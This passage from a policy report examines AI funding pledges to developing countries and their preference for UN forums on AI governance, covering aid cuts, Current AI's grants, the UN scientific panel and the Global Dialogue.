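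Other American projects ended more visibly. USAID had worked with the Mozilla Foundation to train future AI specialists in responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and elsewhere. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down*, the cancellation put $1.8 million at risk, along with plans to expand to Colombia and Ghana.

Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The FCDO's budget for aid programmes will fall from £9.3 billion in 2024–25 to £6.19 billion in 2027–28, according to Bond (2025), a network of British aid organisations. Africa will lose more than most, as the FCDO plans to cut its regional programme funding there from £1.5 billion in 2024–25 to £818 million in 2026–27 and £677 million in 2028–29, according to Civil Service World's *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts*.

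AI4D seems to have survived so far. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, still lists a British budget of £53 million and an end date of March 2029. New projects have also started. LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives* records that four organisations launched an Asian policy network in February 2026 with three years of British and Canadian support. IDRC is also setting up a computing cluster for university research in Africa.

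The money for the remaining years is less secure than the budget suggests. Vota found only one line for digital work in FCDO's spending plans, a "Global Tech" directorate with £70 million over three years. FCDO has not said publicly whether AI4D belongs to this directorate. If it does, AI4D would need about half of the £70 million, leaving little for FCDO's promises on internet access and digital public services. FCDO's latest development policy, published in July 2026, does not list digital work among its priorities.

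FCDO has also announced a programme to apply AI to weather forecasting, crop engineering and drug discovery for developing countries. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* gives no sum, so the programme cannot yet count as replacement funding.

Cuts elsewhere in the aid budget can also weaken AI projects. AI4D supports PROMPTS, a tool that sorts messages from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya so that health workers can answer urgent ones first. The tool helps only if the women can reach a clinic with staff and medicine, so cuts to health aid could make it less useful even if a donor protected all its AI funding.

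### Current AI and its first grants

Current AI, a nonprofit with the same broad aim as the public interest platform in the Paris statement, launched at the summit with $400 million in commitments. The French government provided €100 million, about a quarter of the total. Other backers included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, calls the backers funders rather than investors because they do not expect a return, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

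Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026 its commitments were a little over $400 million, hardly more than at its launch.

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit. It gave $3.2 million, less than 1% of what its funders had committed, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include data sets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline tools that let Indigenous communities in the Amazon keep their data within their territory. Lebanon is outside the four regions covered here, so developing countries as defined in this report received somewhat less than $3.2 million.

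Besides grants, Current AI spends money on developing technology. It worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and published the design for others to build on. It also launched an open-source chatbot, which ten organisations assembled in seven weeks. Both could be useful in poorer countries, but neither provides funding to universities there.

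Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". That is fair for a project on one community's language, where a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for years of recording. It is less convincing for an organisation that hopes to build a free public alternative to commercial AI, from chips to apps, because language models and chips are expensive whoever makes them.

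Of the five developing countries that helped found the public interest platform, only Kenya is among the places where the first grants went. An organisation in Brazil, which was not a founding member, also received money. As with the university labs, a government's formal role has so far been a poor predictor of where the grants go.

Some of the money around the Paris summit also came from the Bletchley funders. AI4D and the Gates Foundation put £8 million into a hub for African languages. This is probably the $10 million that Devex reported, since the two sums are almost equal and Masakhane was in talks to serve as the hub. It is easy to count such money twice when adding up announcements from several summits.

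### What the $250 billion was

The New Delhi infrastructure total is 2,500 times the Bletchley pledge. It consists entirely of commercial investments that companies said they would make in AI infrastructure in India, and no share is known to be reserved for another developing country. Some of the plans may not have been new, because the Indian government had publicised several large ones before the summit.

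Hosts have a reason to publicise such totals, and India is not the only one that does. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when France hosted the G7 in June 2026, President Macron could point to a plan by the Japanese company SoftBank to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres. That figure is a maximum. A company can announce the largest version of a plan, build the first stage and decide on the rest once it knows how many customers it has. A donor can also fail to pay, but its pledge usually has a budget that outsiders can check.

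Other developing countries might still benefit indirectly from India's data centres. Companies in Nepal or Sri Lanka could rent capacity nearby or buy cheaper services from Indian firms, but they would pay commercial prices.

The money announced in New Delhi explicitly for other countries is harder to measure. The World Bank funding that the American delegation announced could help a government that already knows which AI systems it needs. But World Bank money often comes as loans, and some of it may well return to American suppliers.

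### The sums side by side

The dollar figures below use the exchange rate in the Bletchley announcement, £80 million to $100 million. The British budget for AI4D overlaps with the Bletchley total, so adding them would count some money twice.

| Pledge | Kind of money | For whom | Promised | Per year | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley collaboration, all funders | Grants | Africa first | $100 million over five years | $20 million | No joint total |
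| AI4D, British budget including Asia | Grants | Mainly Africa and Asia | $66 million over five years | $13 million | $8 million by April 2025 |
| Seoul | – | – | Nothing | – | – |
| Current AI | Grants and its own projects | Worldwide | $400 million | $80 million if spread over five years | $3.2 million in grants by July 2026 |
| New Delhi infrastructure total | Commercial investment | India | $250 billion | No common period | No comparable figure |

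A large AI data centre, including its chips, can cost tens of billions of dollars. Even if one cost only $10 billion, the Bletchley collaboration and Current AI would together need a century to pay for it with the roughly $100 million a year they have promised. SoftBank's planned investment in France alone is more than a thousand times Britain's entire budget for AI4D.

The comparison shows that these pledges fall far short of closing the gap in computing power, but the grants were not meant to buy a data centre. At the market prices that India's technology minister quoted, $3.2 million would cover about 200 one-month rentals of eight advanced chips, enough for many university teams to adapt or test an open model. In South Africa, researchers with Canadian support built air-quality sensors that use AI for about $100 each and had installed 30 of them by early 2025. For work like this, getting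 the money before the students leave matters more than getting a large sum.

### Why investment is not aid

Investors expect a profit, so companies build where they expect paying customers, reliable power and stable rules. India can offer a much larger market than The Gambia. The company owns what it builds and can sell or close it. Host governments often offer tax relief, land or cheap electricity in return for the investment, so the public bears part of the cost. Calling such a project "support" for a developing country would be misleading, because people there will pay for the service.

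Still, investment can pay for power lines, buildings and thousands of chips at once, which aid has never done in this field. If the business does well, its income also pays for repairs and for replacing worn-out chips. Grants stop when a programme ends, as AI4D will in March 2029, or when a government changes its mind, as when USAID's partners lost their funding. A lab that depends on one donor can lose its computers and its staff in the same month.

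Aid is better suited to work that has few paying customers. Microsoft describes 26 projects in more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, with the Gates Foundation among the partners. Some of these languages, such as Awngi and Tjwao, are unlikely to attract a company looking for profit. Aid is also better suited to training regulators. A technology company could easily afford to fund that, but it would then be paying to train the people who are supposed to supervise it.

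A small grant can also come before investment and give a later investor results to judge, but this works only where someone will eventually pay for the service. Grants paid for the South African sensors before anyone knew whether they would work, and the researchers then agreed with an internet provider, Evotel, to use its network to install them nationwide. In Ghana, an AI4D lab won a further €1.03 million, but this was also public money, from the French embassy.

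Britain now wants to move in this direction across its aid programme. Civil Service World reported that the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, promised a "shift to investment and mutually beneficial partnerships" and an end to country allocations for G20 members other than Turkey. The shift makes some sense for AI in Indonesia or South Africa, where companies have customers and governments have their own budgets. But in Malawi or Burkina Faso, investors are unlikely to replace a grant for a university lab.

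Uncertainty about payments is itself harmful. Vota warns that ministries in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda include British support in their digital plans and discover that the money is missing only when they try to carry out those plans. If they knew earlier, they could look for another funder or choose a smaller project. He wants FCDO to state whether its targets still stand and where the money for them is in its budget, which would cost almost nothing. Funders at the next summit could also publish, on the day they announce a pledge, how much of the money is new, who will pay it and in which years.

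## Why many developing countries prefer the United Nations

Of the 105 developing countries, 65 have endorsed none of the four main summit texts. All of them have a seat and a vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Many of their governments say that the UN should lead on AI. Since August 2025 it has had two bodies for civilian AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

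### What a seat in the General Assembly is worth

Every member state can take part in the UN General Assembly, whereas a summit's host chooses whom to invite. No country has a veto there, unlike in the Security Council. Developing countries hold 54% of the votes, so together they can pass most resolutions against the wishes of richer states. A majority can create a body and write its rules, but these resolutions don't bind governments, so they can't force the United States, for example, to share its chips.

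A state that owes two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that at the February 2026 meeting where the Assembly appointed the AI panel, it also noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to fall below that limit.

Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition founded in 1964 that now has 134 members and usually speaks jointly with China. One delegation speaks for the whole group; Iraq did so in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. A mission with three diplomats can therefore leave most of a text on AI to the group and step in only where it disagrees. Uruguay, which has endorsed only one of the four summit texts, was speaking at the UN in 2026 for more countries than India counted at the New Delhi summit. Joint positions are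 vaguer, however, because 134 governments agree more easily on the need for money than on what to do about open models.

The main AI initiatives outside the UN leave most countries out. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven of them, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) describes a paradox in which there are many frameworks but few regular participants. It also argues that states keep the decisive role even in frameworks that include companies and civil society. If so, developing countries have more reason to worry about which governments take part than about whether companies do.

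The UN also offers continuity, because a body created by the Assembly keeps meeting whether or not a government volunteers to host it. This continuity is less certain for the AI panel and the Dialogue, whose mandates the Assembly can reconsider at a review in its session that opens in September 2027.

### From two resolutions to two new bodies

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on capacity building. Each country backed the other's resolution. Developing countries led neither, but both resolutions focused on development, probably because the sponsors wanted those countries' support.

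China followed up with the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a group of supportive states at the UN. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) reports that China and its partners were expanding training in the Global South.

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They decided to set up the scientific panel and the Dialogue but left the rules for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the eleven months of negotiations on those rules.

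The drafts show at least one change that favoured developing countries. Under a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), panel members were to be chosen for expertise and for geographic and gender balance. Under the final clause, the Secretary-General should also consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries", and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The UN General Assembly adopted this clause by consensus on 26 August in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The drafts don't show who proposed the change, but it matches what the G77 wanted. The public record of the summits contains no comparable change to a draft.

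Other parts of the resolution also favour developing countries. Both the panel and the Dialogue must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Dialogue's subjects include capacity gaps, and the resolution specifically mentions high-performance computing.

The G77 did not get everything it wanted. Its speaker said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union had pressed for a scientifically independent panel and a Dialogue that included companies and civil society, and the resolution provides for both. The resolution provides no new money, so the UN secretariat has to support the two bodies "within existing resources", and travel support for delegates from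 developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

### Who sits on the panel

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, four days before the New Delhi summit opened. The table lists the nationalities given in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) alongside those of members of the two expert bodies that came out of the summits.

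| Region | UN scientific panel | Advisory panel of the summits' safety report | Network of safety institutes | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 (20%) | 3 (9%) | 1 (10%) | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 (10%) | 3 (9%) | 0 | 17% |
| South and Southeast Asia, without Singapore | 3 (8%) | 3 (9%) | 0 | 9% |
| All developing countries | 15 (38%) | 9 (28%) | 1 (10%) | 54% |
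| Total seats | 40 | 32 | 10 | – |

Africa gains the most from the UN's rules, while South and Southeast Asia are no better represented than on the summits' panel. Even at the UN, developing countries' representation is well below their share of the membership.

The panels differ more in what their members do than in numbers. Members of the UN panel write their own report and have full discretion over its content, while the nominees to the summits' panel only comment on a draft. Two regular critics of how AI companies treat other languages and cultures could be outvoted on the UN panel, but they would at least help write its report.

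Five of the fifteen come from countries that have endorsed no summit text: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda. But Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda, which have endorsed all four summit texts and have seats on the summits' panel, have no nationals on the UN panel. A country with an established place at the summits could therefore lose from a move to the UN.

The table counts the UN panel's members by nationality and the summits' panel by nominating government. Nationality is a generous measure of developing countries' representation, because some members work abroad. Rita Orji of Nigeria is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton. The UN panel's members also serve in a personal capacity, so they have no duty to argue for their governments. Some specialists also work on both sides, as Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both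 reports and Balaraman Ravindran of India sits on both panels.

The panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report in July. The report gives developing countries strong evidence for their main complaint. By its estimate, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most countries depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". The panel concludes that access to AI tools alone does not bring equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills and working institutions.

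The panel also warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management keeps falling behind AI's abilities, and says that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The New Delhi Declaration, adopted five months earlier at the summit that developing countries attended in the largest numbers, contains nothing similar. The panel's report, in which these countries have more say, therefore gives more space to severe risks.

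### What the G77 asked for in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Estonia and El Salvador, which has endorsed none of the summit texts. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is 84% of UN members, and far more than the 100 to 118 countries that Indian officials counted at the New Delhi summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants.

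The G77 had prepared for months. In January the Group of 77 (2026) asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would come first, and for financing and technology transfer. In April it went through the draft programme almost line by line, requesting more speaking time for ministers and asking whether there would be interpreters. Because its members' delegations were often small, it also urged the co-chairs to keep to their plan to avoid simultaneous sessions.

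The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs identified. The table compares these areas and the panel's report with what the group had requested.

| Request | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capacity building that goes beyond access to tools | In the areas of convergence: "capacity, not access alone" |
| Financing, including a Global Fund for AI | Investment is "essential", but with no sum and no mention of the fund |
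| A central role for the UN | The UN "offers a distinctive convening platform" |
| Attention to AI's environmental effects | Missing from the areas of convergence, but the panel's report covers them |
| Travel support | Still dependent on voluntary donors |

The co-chairs' summary reflects developing countries' views most closely in its description of the problem. Its second area of convergence lists gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions, a list that closely follows the G77's own. However, the co-chairs wrote the summary and governments did not negotiate it, so it is not binding.

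In Geneva, the Group of 77 called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The wording on the UN's role is weaker than the group wanted. It describes the UN as a convening platform, which is a place to meet, and a government can accept that description while settling everything important elsewhere.

Funding was the clearest disappointment. At the New Delhi summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, according to the South Centre. This was thirty times the Bletchley pledge. In April, the G77 noticed that the fund was missing from the Dialogue's draft programme. In July, the G77 was still asking governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice, which suggests that little had changed. Voluntary financing also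 means that the UN, like the summits, relies on donors who can refuse.

The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Their task is bigger than the first pair's because the resolution requires them to hold talks among governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people that has never endorsed a summit text, could hardly have gained such a role under the summits' present arrangements.

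### Who says the UN should lead

The G77's statements are the broadest evidence that developing countries prefer the UN, but they may overstate how much individual members care, because a government gives up nothing by agreeing to a group statement.

The leaders of BRICS took a similar position in their July 2025 statement on AI, writing that the UN was central to global AI governance and that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". They promised to help get the panel and the Dialogue working. They also accepted a complementary role for regional bodies and forums that include companies, so a member could attend an AI summit without contradicting the statement.

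Brazil has argued most forcefully for the UN, and President Lula did so at the New Delhi summit itself. Mexico welcomed the UN panel's geographic balance and regretted that the United States had forced a vote on it. The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that governance could not be "decided by a handful of large economies alone" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

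Some civil society groups go further than their governments. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two coalitions complained that the "many summits" had failed to tackle corporate power and the extraction of labour and minerals. They asked the Dialogue for publicly owned computing power and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate talks under which richer countries take on heavier duties. The Dialogue can't impose duties on anyone, so the coalitions had less reason to expect this from it than from a treaty conference.

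Few governments rely on the UN alone. India belongs to the G77 but left the UN out of its own summit declaration. At the summit, it also gave the Dialogue's organisers a place to consult delegates from developing countries. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers congratulated India on the summit, acknowledged China's AI conference in Shanghai and reaffirmed the leaders' statement on AI, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. That September, with India as chair, BRICS leaders again endorsed the "central role of the UN in the international system", according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

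India could shape an AI summit as host and still use the G77 to ask rich countries for money. Using both routes makes sense for a country with enough diplomats to work everywhere. Brazil, Kenya and Egypt also use more than one route. France brought all four countries into the G7's AI discussions in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A few developing countries have withheld support from the UN's new bodies. Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the panel, and Tunisia abstained. A week later, Paraguay endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The UN's summary of the vote records no explanation from either country.

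### Slow, weak and opposed by Washington

The UN took more than 21 months to get from the Compact to the first Dialogue. In that time, France and India each held a summit, and AI continued to advance. The panel cites research which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times between the Compact and the Dialogue.

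Most of the delay came from governments negotiating the rules and choosing the panel's members. Once the panel met, it produced a report in about four months, so later reports should come faster. But the panel started without an agreed procedure for its report. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

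Critics can fairly say that UN texts are weak because so many governments have to accept them. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. But summit texts are hardly stronger, since signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes. The UN's advantage is that even weak wording can be built on, because each resolution refers back to earlier ones and diplomats can quote last year's text in this year's negotiation. A summit host can easily drop earlier commitments, as happened in New Delhi with what ministers had agreed about severe risks in Seoul.

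The UN's lack of technical capacity is harder to answer. The UN has no laboratory that can test a frontier model, and its panel's job is to review existing research. Governments could divide the work, with safety institutes running the tests and the UN panel explaining the results to everyone. Developing countries would still depend on a network in which Kenya is their only representative. To change that, they would need more institutes of their own or a right to commission tests, and the UN offers neither.

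The United States let the 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote. The result was 117 to 2, with two abstentions and 72 member states not voting. Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The vote showed that the United States could not stop the panel, which even has two American members, the most the rules allow for any country. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, and they can ignore the UN if their government does. Supporters of the UN can reply that the summits have not solved this problem either. The United States refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi only when the text committed it to almost nothing. A country such as Uganda or El Salvador may be choosing between two forums with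 little influence over Washington, and it has a vote only at the UN.

Travel also remains a problem. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, where most developing countries already have diplomats, but their AI officials need visas and plane tickets. The South Centre proposes holding the third Dialogue in a developing country. That would suit technical experts and local groups, though a small state with a permanent mission in New York might find it harder to attend.

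### Shanghai, Paris and the G20

China has meanwhile started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan. At least 16 of the 29 founders (55%) are therefore developing countries, compared with 39% of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

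Unlike the summits, the new organisation is intergovernmental and will have a permanent headquarters. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes the training and infrastructure that Beijing is offering to win support in the Global South. Poorer states have long requested this kind of help. But the headquarters will be in Shanghai, and China is likely to supply much of the money and technology, so members could come to depend on one powerful government instead of on a summit host.

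According to Xinhua, the founders promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. China presents the organisation as compatible with the UN's central role, but it adds another forum, which BRICS leaders had said they wanted to avoid. Brazil's signature is the most surprising, because in February Lula had named this plan among the forums that could not replace the UN. His government may have decided that membership was still worthwhile, particularly if it brings access to Chinese technology. The leaked American draft letter about such bodies suggests that joining could also have disadvantages.

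Three proposals from late 2026 would add more options. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The six included France and Canada, so at most four were developing countries. The Call is much closer to the smaller meeting at Bletchley than to the open summits that followed.

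Two weeks later, Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This proposal best fits what the G77 and Brazil have said about the UN's role. The deadline looks ambitious, since the UN spent eleven months on the rules for a panel and a two-day meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to win over the United States.

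Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Six of the G20's 19 member countries (32%) are developing: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. That is about the same share as at Bletchley, although this time the African Union will have its own seat.

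To follow all of this in 2027, a government would need people at the New York Dialogue in May, the Geneva summit in June, the review of the Global Digital Compact from September and, if it had a seat, the G20 meetings. India and Brazil can manage that. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends formally coordinating the summits with the UN panel and the Dialogue. Even a shared calendar and early exchange of drafts would help a ministry with two AI officials, and neither would require a new treaty.
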